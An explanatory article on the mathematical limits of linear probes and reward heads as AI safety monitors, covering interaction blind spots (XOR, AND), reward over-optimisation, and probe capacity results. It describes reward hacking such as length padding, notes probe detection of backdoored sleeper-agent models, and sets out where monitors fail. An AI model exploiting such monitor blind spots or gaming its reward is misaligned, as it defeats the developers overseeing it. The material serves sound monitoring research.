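# The representational limits of linear probes and reward heads in monitoring AI systems

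## How linear probes and reward heads are used to monitor AI systems

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict what text comes next. Developers can monitor the model by reading what it writes or by examining these numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful. A reward head is the final layer of a reward model, a network that scores responses by how well people are likely to rate them. Both usually compute their score by multiplying each internal number by a fixed weight, adding up the products and adding a constant.

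A linear probe or reward head applies the same weights to every input, so its weighted sum cannot, by itself, count one piece of evidence differently depending on another. Whether this leaves gaps in a safety monitor depends largely on what the network has computed before the sum.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer adds the outputs of two modules to the vector (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle, transforms each token's vector separately. The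 vector at a given layer is called the activation. A feature is a property of the input that the activation encodes, or that a designer supplies as a number.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe as a way to study image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: the instruments take readings and never alter the thing they measure. To build one for a language model, a developer collects labelled examples (harmful and harmless prompts, say), runs them through the model with its weights frozen, and saves the activation h at one layer. The probe's score is

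s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. Logistic regression then picks the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In use, the monitor flags an input whenever the probability exceeds a threshold.

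A prompt has many tokens and therefore many activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations and score the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define their linear baseline by scoring each token and averaging the scores. The two methods give the same result for a linear probe but generally not for a nonlinear one.

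A difference-in-means probe is simpler still because it needs no regression. It takes the average activation of one class minus that of the other and uses the result as w. Barez and colleagues recount how MacDiarmid and co-workers used this method in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave harmfully in response to a trigger. The contrasting examples were generic, such as a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. They contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. MacDiarmid and co-workers attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This was therefore an easy case, and it is a poor guide to how linear probes perform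 on harder ones.

### The reward head

A reward model starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a head that outputs one number, and in the standard recipe, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out, they use only the output at the final token of the response. *CRISP* (2026), which builds reward models for cultural propriety, gives the usual linear form:

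r = w·h_last + b

Here h_last is the activation at the last token, where the attention modules can gather information from the whole prompt and response.

People find it hard to give a response an absolute mark and easier to say which of two they prefer, so the training data consist of pairs. For a prompt x, let y_w be the response the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, which turns differences in score into probabilities of preference, gives

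P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the preferred response scores 3 and the other scores 1, the model assigns a probability of about 0.88 to the rater's choice, and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the constant b cancels, and a reward of 3 can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses.

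When the layers beneath it stay frozen, the reward head is very nearly a linear probe. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe this version in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. It is logistic regression on the difference between two activations, with the probability of a preference depending on w·(h_1 − h_2).

Usually, though, developers also train the layers beneath the reward head. *CRISP* adds a randomly initialised head to each of two Qwen3 models and then trains the head and model together. Alain and Bengio point out that training a classifier pushes its last layer to make the classes linearly separable, while separability in earlier layers is only a by-product. A reward head reads the last layer, so if a weighted sum of the current features fits the preference data badly, training can change those features. Training a probe on a frozen model leaves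 the features unchanged. The limits of a weighted sum should therefore show up more often in probes than in fully trained reward models, at least on cases like those in the preference data.

Some reward heads are nonlinear. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the typical reward model as a shallow MLP on top of a pretrained language model's last layer.

### Over-optimisation and the jobs a linear readout can do

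Reward models exist mainly to train other models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the process into collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and using reinforcement learning to make a language model (the "policy") produce responses that score highly. Because the reward head's score is the target in that last step, training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

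Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score past the point at which the true objective stops improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and measures how the true score rises and then falls. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what people wanted. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

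Raters often prefer fuller answers, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy then learns to pad. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared a creative-writing model trained against a scalar reward model with one trained by the paper's own method. The first model's responses were about 45% longer (a mean length of 1,872 against 1,292) and contained about seven times as much redundant explanation and self-praise. The two runs differed in both the kind of reward model and the training algorithm, so the gap cannot be attributed to the linear form of the reward head.

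Reward models can be biased towards either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward models on school mathematics problems with concise and verbose solutions. A model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the verbose one and 50% when it was the concise one. A Llama-based model from AllenAI had the opposite bias, choosing the correct solution 56% of the time when it was the verbose one and 81% when it was the concise one.

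A linear readout can also detect harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that score a model's output as it is generated, with scores smoothed over neighbouring tokens so that one stray high value does not cause a whole response to be flagged. In this use, no model need be trained against the score, although users may try to evade detection.

Finally, developers can fit a probe to activations that accompany reward hacking and use it to detect when optimisation has gone too far. Gao and colleagues could see the true score fall in their experiments because they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. Developers training a real chatbot need a warning from another source because they have no gold score. The only measure readily available to them is the proxy reward, which keeps rising even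 after the true score starts to fall.

A rare error can matter more in a reward head than in a harm detector. Misclassifying one response in ten thousand barely changes a detector's accuracy, but if a reward head scores one response in ten thousand too highly, reinforcement learning can find that response and make it common.

### Interactions and blind spots

Raters tend to prefer long answers when a question needs detail and short answers otherwise. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature (length) on the target depends on another (whether the question needs detail).

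Suppose a reward head received only two features, the response's length L and the prompt's need for detail D. Its score would be r = w_L·L + w_D·D + b. Two responses to the same prompt share the same D, so their rewards differ by w_L·(L_1 − L_2). The head therefore scores the longer answer higher on every question if w_L is positive, and the shorter answer higher if w_L is negative. More preference data of the same kind would only help determine whether the head fails on questions that need detail or on those that don't.

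A failure like that is a blind spot, a class of cases that a monitor misjudges because of the monitor's form, no matter how much data of the same kind its developers train it on. One remedy is to add a product term, w_LD·L·D, which lets the effect of length on the score vary with the question. Oldfield and colleagues build similar probes, which add products of activation values to the ordinary weighted sum.

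A linear probe can handle some interactions between features. For example, the word "kill" is alarming in most requests but harmless in one about stopping a computer process, a case that Lambert recalls several chatbots getting wrong in 2023. If a probe had one feature for "kill" with a weight of +2 and another for computer processes with a weight of −2, a threshold of 1 would sort all four combinations correctly. But when a feature's effect reverses, as the effect of length does, no choice of weights and threshold can sort every combination correctly.

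An earlier layer may also solve the problem. If it has already computed a feature M, meaning "the length suits the question", the head only needs to give M a positive weight. The head is still a weighted sum, but it now gets both groups of questions right. **A readout that is linear in the activations can be highly nonlinear in the text**, because every layer beneath it has applied nonlinear steps. Whether a linear monitor can represent a pattern in language therefore depends on which features reach it.

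Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The probe's error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the photograph that was not in the pixels, so the improvement came entirely from rearranging that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw data of the image file. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph. Even untrained layers helped in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, where the random weights present before training cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. The largest part of that gain came from the first nonlinear step.

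Many monitoring errors do not come from the linear form of the probe or reward head. The monitor may have been trained on too few examples, or on examples unlike those it is used on (distribution shift). Lambert makes a similar distinction for reward models between approximation error, where the model cannot fit the preferences, and estimation error, where it has fitted the sample badly. Lambert considers it an open question which of the many sources of error produces the failures people see. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an error comes from the monitor's form or its training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The training data may have held too few such prompts, or the layer may have had no feature that a weighted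 sum could use to separate sounding harmful from being harmful.

A fair test of why a probe fails holds the activations fixed and changes one thing at a time. If more varied training data removes the error, the data were at fault. If the error persists but a nonlinear probe trained on the same data removes it, the probe's linear form was at fault. If neither change works, the layer may not contain the information. Even this test may not separate data from form, because an error can respond to changes in either. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts helped, at more than ten times the training cost, but so did changing how the probe combined its token scores.

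### How to score a monitor

Most studies of probes report one of three measures.

- AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the monitor flags).
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of positives the monitor flags and the share of negatives it lets through.

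AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it somewhat overstates how well they work as monitors, which do need one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that AUROC held up when probes moved from a base model to two of its successors, but a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. When harmful prompts are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber true ones. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones.

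### Why developers choose linear probes

One reason to monitor AI systems with probes is that they cost little to run. A probe uses activations the model already computes, and a linear probe adds only about one multiplication for each number in the activation vector. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probe performed about as well as a prompted Gemini model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. That probe was nonlinear, and a linear probe requires even less computation.

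Linear probes also need little data, since they have only one weight per activation value and a constant. Papers sometimes call much larger probes "lightweight" too. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three safety benchmarks and concludes that safety information is linearly separable inside the model. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on that model's final layer would need about four thousand. High scores from such large probes do not show that a linear probe would score as well.

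The remaining reason for using linear probes comes from interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally. A powerful probe might compute a property itself, from information that the model never combined. *How to Probe* (2025) argues that a linear probe has so little capacity that its results must reflect what the frozen network encodes. To check whether a probe is computing the property itself, researchers use control tasks, in which they assign labels at random and measure how well the probe learns them. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and advise using simple probes where possible.

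That argument is strong for a scientist studying what a model represents, but weaker for someone running a monitor. If the monitor's answers are right on new inputs, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe did the last step of the computation. Overfitting is still a concern, because a probe that can learn random labels can also learn accidental patterns in its training set and then fail in use.

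## What a linear readout cannot represent: the mathematical results

Length improves answers to some questions and spoils answers to others. A standard example from reinforcement learning has the same structure: a controller has to keep a pole upright. Let s1 be the pole's angle in degrees, positive when it leans right, and s2 its angular velocity in degrees per second, positive when it swings right. A pole that leans 10 degrees right and swings right at 5 degrees per second is about to fall. A pole that leans 10 degrees left and swings right at the same speed is righting itself. The controller needs an estimate V of how good each state is, and a linear estimate has the form

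V = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + b

Raising s2 by one always changes V by w2, so a swing to the right counts as good in both states or bad in both. Adding the product of the two numbers repairs this:

V = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + w12·s1·s2 + b

Raising s2 by one now changes V by w2 + w12·s1, which depends on the angle. With w12 = −1 and all other weights at zero, the falling pole gets −50 and the righting pole gets +50. The mirror-image states, where the pole swings left, also get the correct values.

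The repaired estimate is still a weighted sum, now of three features instead of two, and the fitting procedure is the same. Choosing which product to add is the hard part, because an activation vector with several thousand numbers has millions of possible pairs, whereas two numbers have only one.

### AND and XOR

How much a missing product matters depends on the interaction and on whether the readout has to classify cases or put a value on them. Two small tables show the difference. In both, the features a and b are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the four combinations are equally common.

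Suppose an AI system writes patches for broken software. Let a mean that the patch edits the right file and b that it contains the right code. The patch is worth 1 if both hold and nothing otherwise, so its value is a AND b, or ab. To find the best linear approximation, rewrite the product as

ab = −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + (a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

The last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with both a and b, so no weighted sum of them can capture any of it. Dropping it leaves the least-squares fit, −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b.

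| a | b | True value (a AND b) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A threshold at 0.5 sorts all four rows correctly. A monitor that only has to flag working patches loses nothing by being linear.

The same score is faulty as a reward because editing the right file raises it by 0.5 even when the code is wrong, which makes the patch worthless. Suppose a policy can either attempt a full fix, which succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise gets neither the file nor the code right, or always edit the right file with useless code. The attempt has an average true value of 0.4 and an average score of 0.15. The useless edit has a true value of 0 but a score of 0.25, so reinforcement learning favours it. The same would happen on any problem where the chance of a full fix is below one half.

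Reward heads are trained on comparisons rather than by least squares, but they have the same fault. Suppose raters see every pairing of the four kinds of patch equally often, always prefer the working one, and choose at random between two useless ones. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over linear scores then gives a and b a weight of about 1.29 each. The fitted head predicts that raters will prefer a patch with the right file and the wrong code to one with both wrong about 78% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Adding a feature for ab from a lower layer would help, but more comparisons of the same kind would not.

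A feature that counts only when another is absent, such as the word "kill" when the text isn't about computer processes, behaves like AND. The best linear fit to the value a(1 − b) is 0.25 + 0.5a − 0.5b. This classifies the cases correctly but gets their values wrong, because it subtracts 0.5 for b even when a is absent and b should have no effect.

XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, is harder. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives an example from monitoring. A chatbot makes a mistake if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. If a means "the request is harmful" and b means "the chatbot refuses", a mistake is a XOR b.

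| a (harmful) | b (refuses) | Mistake (a XOR b) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

No line separates the mistakes from the other cases. Suppose some score w_a·a + w_b·b + c were positive for the two mistakes and zero or negative for the other two cases. For the mistakes, w_a + c > 0 and w_b + c > 0, so w_a + w_b + 2c > 0. For the other two cases, c ≤ 0 and w_a + w_b + c ≤ 0, so w_a + w_b + 2c ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so no such score exists. Geometrically, the four cases are the corners of a square, and each class occupies two opposite corners. The centre of the square is the midpoint of both pairs, so it would have to be on both sides of the line.

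The least-squares fit gives both features a weight of zero and every case a score of 0.5, because neither feature alone predicts mistakes. Half of the harmful requests lead to mistakes, as do half of the harmless ones, and the same is true of refusals and non-refusals. Adding the product of the two features, ab, makes an exact fit possible, since a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab. The pole problem has the same structure, with lean and swing in place of request and refusal.

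### When no linear predictor beats a constant

*LEACE* (2023), a paper about deleting unwanted information from activations, extends the XOR result to any number of features. It proves that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the separate predictions. Squared error and the logistic loss, which developers use to train most linear probes, are both convex.

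One half of the proof assumes that all classes have the same average activation. Replacing any linear predictor's predictions within each class by their average does not increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, that average equals its prediction at the class's average activation, which is the same for every class. The replacement therefore predicts the same thing for every input, so the best constant predictor does at least as well as the linear one.

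The other half starts from unequal averages and finds a linear predictor that beats the constant. For two classes and the logistic loss, let p be the share of positive cases, and let μ1 and μ0 be the average activations of positives and negatives. The best constant predictor gives every input the probability p. Starting from there, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

p(1 − p)(μ0 − μ1)

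If the averages differ, this is not zero, and a small step in the direction μ1 − μ0, which is the difference-in-means probe, lowers the loss. So whenever any linear probe can beat a constant on the logistic loss, so can the difference-in-means direction, though perhaps by less. *LEACE* gives the argument for any number of classes and shows that equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every activation value.

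Balanced XOR meets the condition. Among mistakes, a and b both average one half, and they average one half among the other cases too.

A developer can check the condition by computing two averages. On real activations the averages will almost never match exactly, so the theorem rarely shows that a linear probe is useless. It also doesn't measure partial failures. For example, the class averages in the AND table are far apart, but half the cases still get the wrong score relative to the case with neither feature.

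*LEACE* uses the theorem to build an eraser, which shifts activations just enough to make the class averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a yes-or-no property, once the activations have been rescaled to vary equally in all directions, this removes at most one direction. Thousands of directions remain, and a nonlinear probe may still recover the property from how they combine.

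### Why a threshold still gets three XOR cases in four

A simple rule does better than a constant on XOR. It reports a mistake whenever the request is harmful or the chatbot refuses (a + b > 0.5). It is wrong only about harmful requests that the chatbot refused, so its accuracy over the four cases is 75%, compared with 50% for a constant.

The theorem allows this because accuracy is not a convex loss. A wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount however confident it was, while its logistic loss grows with confidence. The score 2a + 2b − 1 applies the rule with moderate confidence. Its three correct answers each have a loss of 0.31, but its wrong answer has a score of 3, or 95% confidence, and a loss of 3.05. The average loss is 1.00. A constant prediction of one half has a loss of 0.69, so logistic regression settles on the constant rather than the 75% rule. Lee and Kondor's trained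 linear probes performed at chance on a planted XOR. An accuracy of 75% on balanced XOR is therefore no evidence that a monitor represents the interaction, since the best linear threshold reaches 75% without representing it.

For balanced XOR, every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the four cases are symmetric about the centre of the square. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that equal class averages do not guarantee this result in general, since AUROC depends only on how a score ranks pairs of cases. For example, a feature could be 0 for every harmless prompt, 1 for nine in ten harmful prompts and −9 for the rest. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives the feature no weight, yet ranking prompts by the feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.9. Chance-level performance from logistic regression is therefore weaker evidence against the linear form than it looks, because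 a good linear monitor can exist that minimising the training loss does not find.

How common each kind of case is matters at least as much. In the chatbot example, suppose that 90% of conversations are harmless requests that the chatbot answers, 5% are harmless requests it refuses, 4% are harmful requests it refuses and 1% are harmful requests it answers. Any linear threshold must misjudge at least one of these four groups. The most accurate one reports a mistake only when b − a is above 0.5, so it misjudges only the smallest group. It is right 99% of the time but misses every harmful request that the chatbot answered. Because the class averages are far apart in this population, the theorem does not reveal this failure, and neither would the overall accuracy. Developers would find it only by scoring the four groups separately.

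### Which nonlinear probes to add

Products are one of many ways to go beyond a weighted sum. Lee and Kondor narrow the choice by asking which probe families are small and independent of the coordinates in which a network stores its activations.

The argument begins with two models whose scores for every possible next token match on every input. Each model computes these scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix. Assume that the final activations span all d dimensions of the space and that both matrices have full rank. Then d suitably chosen token scores determine the whole final activation in either model, which can be found by solving d linear equations. Because both models produce the same d scores, the activations of one equal those of the other multiplied by a fixed invertible matrix. If the models also add a constant to each score, the activations may differ by a fixed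 shift as well. A change of the form h' = Ah + t is called affine.

The numbers in an activation depend on the choice of origin and axes, as map coordinates do. Whether a simple probe can read a property should not depend on that choice. Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a probe family can produce a set of scores in one coordinate system, it can produce the same scores in any other.

A linear probe remains linear when the activations h are replaced by Ah + t, because a weighted sum of Ah + t is another weighted sum of h plus a constant. A family of probes that allows only a few selected products does not keep its form under this change. Lee and Kondor give the example of the single term x1². Replacing x1 by x1 + x2 turns it into x1² + 2·x1·x2 + x2², which has three terms. A probe allowed only one term could represent the property in the first coordinate system but not in the second,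 although the activations hold the same information in both.

The theorem also requires the family to be a linear space, meaning that adding or rescaling its scores gives scores in the family, and to have a finite number of coefficients. For continuous scores, the only nonzero families that meet all the requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds every square and every pairwise product.

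The proof works by elimination.

1. A family that contains every shifted copy of a function also contains its derivatives, which are limits of differences between copies. In a finite family this leaves only polynomials, exponentials, waves and products of these.
2. Stretching the coordinates removes the exponentials and waves. If e^x belongs to the family, so do e^(2x), e^(3x) and so on, and none of them is a weighted sum of the others, so the family would need infinitely many coefficients.
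3. Among the polynomials that remain, invertible changes of coordinates turn any one term of the highest degree into enough others to build all terms of that degree. Derivatives then supply the lower degrees.

The theorem gives a reason to move from linear probes to complete polynomial ones, but it does not imply that polynomial probes detect more than MLP probes do. An MLP probe can absorb an affine change in its first layer, so it is just as independent of coordinates. The theorem excludes MLP probes only because the sum of two MLPs is generally a wider MLP, so MLPs of a given size do not form a linear space. The affine symmetry is also proved only for the final layer. Developers often attach probes to middle layers, which Lee and Kondor expect may have other or merely approximate symmetries.

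The degree a probe needs depends on the task. Lee and Kondor distinguish the degree of a function from the degree needed to classify its cases with a threshold. The two uses of AND above differ in this way: AND contains a product, but degree 1 is enough to classify it. XOR needs degree 2, and three-way parity, which is true when an odd number of three features are true, needs degree 3.

The class-average theorem explains why pairwise products do not help with the parity of three features. A degree-2 probe is a linear probe whose features include all pairwise products. If the three original features are independent and balanced, each product has the same average whether the parity is odd or even. A degree-2 probe with a convex loss is therefore no better than a constant, like a linear probe on XOR. Adding products of a given degree lets a probe represent interactions of that order, but not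 higher ones.

### What the extra terms cost

A polynomial of degree at most 2 in d variables has (d + 2)(d + 1)/2 coefficients. For a model with 5,120-dimensional activations, a degree-2 probe therefore has 13,114,881 coefficients, compared with 5,121 for a linear probe. A degree-3 probe has about 22.4 billion. Fitting the degree-2 probe is still a convex problem, but even at 768 dimensions, Lee and Kondor could not train a complete one within their computing budget.

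Their cheaper alternative is a low-rank probe, which replaces the full set of products with a few products of weighted sums:

score = α_1(u_1·h + c_1)(v_1·h + e_1) + … + α_R(u_R·h + c_R)(v_R·h + e_R) + w·h + b

Each u and v is a direction in activation space, and the rank R is the number of products. XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so it needs only one product. If u_1 computes feature a and v_1 computes feature b, then α_1 = −2 gives the −2ab term and w gives a + b. This works even if the two features are spread over all 5,120 activation values, where the complete polynomial would use millions of coefficients to express the same function.

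| Probe on 5,120 dimensions | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Linear | 5,121 |
| Low-rank, R = 1 | 15,364 |
| Low-rank, R = 16 | 169,009 |
| Complete degree 2 | 13,114,881 |

A change of coordinates turns each direction into another direction, so the rank stays the same, unlike the number of terms in the x1² example. One drawback is that a probe of rank R can express at most R separate products, so someone has to choose R. Another is that fitting is no longer convex, because the unknown u's multiply the unknown v's, so training can end at a suboptimal solution.

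### Why training accuracy proves little

A linear probe that receives only two features cannot compute their XOR. A probe on real activations receives thousands of numbers, and with few enough examples it can fit any labels, including XOR labels.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a flat surface can divide a set of points into two classes. The formula itself was older, and Cover traces its proof back to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. For p points in d dimensions, the number of possible divisions is

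S(p, d) = 2·[C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding the points one at a time. Every division of the first p points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some surface that makes the division can pass through the new point, since tilting that surface slightly puts the point on either side. Requiring the surface to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so S(p, d − 1) divisions extend in both ways. Hence S(p + 1, d) = S(p, d) + S(p, d − 1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

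For the four corners of a square (p = 4, d = 2), the formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16 possible. The other two are XOR and its opposite.

When p is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^p, the total number of possible labellings. A developer with 2,400 labelled prompts and 5,120-dimensional activations is well within this range. If the activations are in general position, some linear probe will separate the prompts perfectly, whether the labels mark harmfulness, follow an XOR or come from coin tosses. A training accuracy of 100% is then guaranteed, so it provides no information about what the network encodes.

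Perfect separation of the training prompts also leaves the labels of new prompts undetermined. Adding any new prompt makes 2,401 points, which can still be divided in any way, so one perfect probe labels the new prompt harmful and another labels it harmless. Cover calls such points ambiguous. His formula implies that with random labels and ten training points per dimension, or 51,200 prompts here, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous.

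A linear readout is likely to separate randomly labelled points perfectly only up to about two points per weight. With 5,120 dimensions and a constant, it can separate exactly half of all labellings of 10,242 points. The change is abrupt in so many dimensions. The readout can separate nearly every labelling if there are 10% fewer points, and almost none if there are 10% more.

Cover's figures overstate the ambiguity real monitors face, because they don't account for two things: points in the same category tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the separating surface midway between the classes. Both help a probe on new data, so linear probes trained on a few thousand prompts can and do generalise. But only testing on held-out prompts can show whether a particular probe has generalised. With XOR labels and 2,400 prompts scattered around the four corners, a linear probe could reach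 100% accuracy in training by exploiting accidental differences between prompts, then do little better than chance on new ones.

Cover shows that the count also applies to polynomial probes, with the number of coefficients replacing the number of weights. A complete degree-2 probe on 5,120 dimensions can fit arbitrary labels on up to 13.1 million points, provided the points are in general position with respect to all the products. So a nonlinear probe's better fit to the training set is not evidence that the property involves an interaction.

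### Features that a network stores but a linear probe cannot read

In the cases so far, the linear probe fails because the target combines features. A linear probe can also fail to read a single feature that the network stores as a direction in its activations, if the network stores too many other features alongside it.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. They are linearly accessible if, for each feature, a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers its value to within a small error. A network may represent far more features than it has dimensions, because only a few are active on any one input. They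 ask how many dimensions a network needs for m features when at most k are active at once.

A classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals from few measurements, shows that about k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice for k active features out of m stored ones if the decoder may be nonlinear. The decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that could have produced the activation. If every feature must be readable by a linear probe, Garg and colleagues prove that the network needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k²·log m is enough. Going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the requirement by roughly ten for a nonlinear decoder and by a factor approaching a hundred for linear probes. The number of stored features matters much less because it enters only through a logarithm. Even with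 linear probes, it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The square comes from interference. A probe for one feature also responds slightly to the directions of the others. If k features are active and their contributions all have the same sign, the total is k times as large as each one, so each must be below 1/k of the permitted error. Among randomly chosen directions, typical overlaps shrink only as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every arrangement of directions. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features, and k of those responses must share a sign.

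The lower bound also holds for the easier task that monitors perform, of deciding whether a feature is present by comparing a score with a threshold. Applying an increasing function, such as the logistic function, to the score does not help, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder would gain.

Their framework also exposes a weakness of difference-in-means probes. Suppose the network represents "about a cat" by the direction (1, 0) and "happy in tone" by (2, 1), and that the two features occur independently. The difference between the average activations of cat and non-cat texts is (1, 0). Used as a probe, it gives a score of 1 to a text that is only about a cat and 2 to one that is only happy. The probe (1, −2) gives these texts scores of 1 and 0, because it is at right angles to the happy direction. Logistic regression,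 unlike a difference in means, can find such a probe when the training data contain both features. Some failures of the simplest linear probes therefore come from the fitting method, and a better linear probe would fix them.

The bounds describe the worst case over all features and all combinations of active features. A network with too few dimensions cannot make every feature linearly readable on every input, but it could still give a feature that matters for safety monitoring, such as harmfulness, a direction that few other features interfere with. Errors from interference should appear on inputs that activate many features at once, and a test set of short, simple prompts would contain few such inputs.

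## Tests with planted interactions in language-model activations

The mathematics establishes what a weighted sum can compute from the features it receives, but not which features a language model supplies. Researchers can test whether a model supplies a particular combination of features by planting an interaction, which means building a label from features they control, such as the XOR of two words in the prompt, and training a linear probe to predict it. If the probe works on new inputs, the network had already combined the features. If it fails while separate probes for the two features work, the layer represents both features but either doesn't represent their combination or represents it in a form the linear probe couldn't find.

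### Planted interactions without a language model

Lee and Kondor began with artificial activations. They set two features to −1 or +1 at random, mixed them into a vector of 64 numbers, and labelled a case positive when the features were equal. Equality is the opposite of XOR, so it is just as hard for a linear probe. After 5,000 training examples, the linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and a complete degree-2 probe had 1.000. The linear probe could not have separated the two classes, because each of the 64 numbers was a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant, with no term for their product.

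In another of their tests, the probes had to predict a value instead of a class. The activation encoded a rectangle's width and height, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the target was the area. The linear probe explained 85% of the variation in area, and the degree-2 probe explained all of it. The linear result is close to the theoretical maximum of six sevenths, or about 86%, for a linear fit to the product of two such numbers. A readout can therefore score fairly well on an average measure of fit while missing the interaction entirely.

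To test higher degrees, Lee and Kondor placed 2N points evenly around a circle and labelled them alternately positive and negative. With N = 2, the points are the corners of a square and the labels are XOR. For every N from 2 to 8, a probe of degree N − 1 stayed at chance and could not fit even the 2N training points, while a probe of degree N classified 98.5% to 99.5% of held-out points correctly. The lower-degree probe fails because the score has to change sign 2N times around the circle, and a polynomial of degree N − 1 can do so at most 2N − 2 times.

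### XORs that a language model computes anyway

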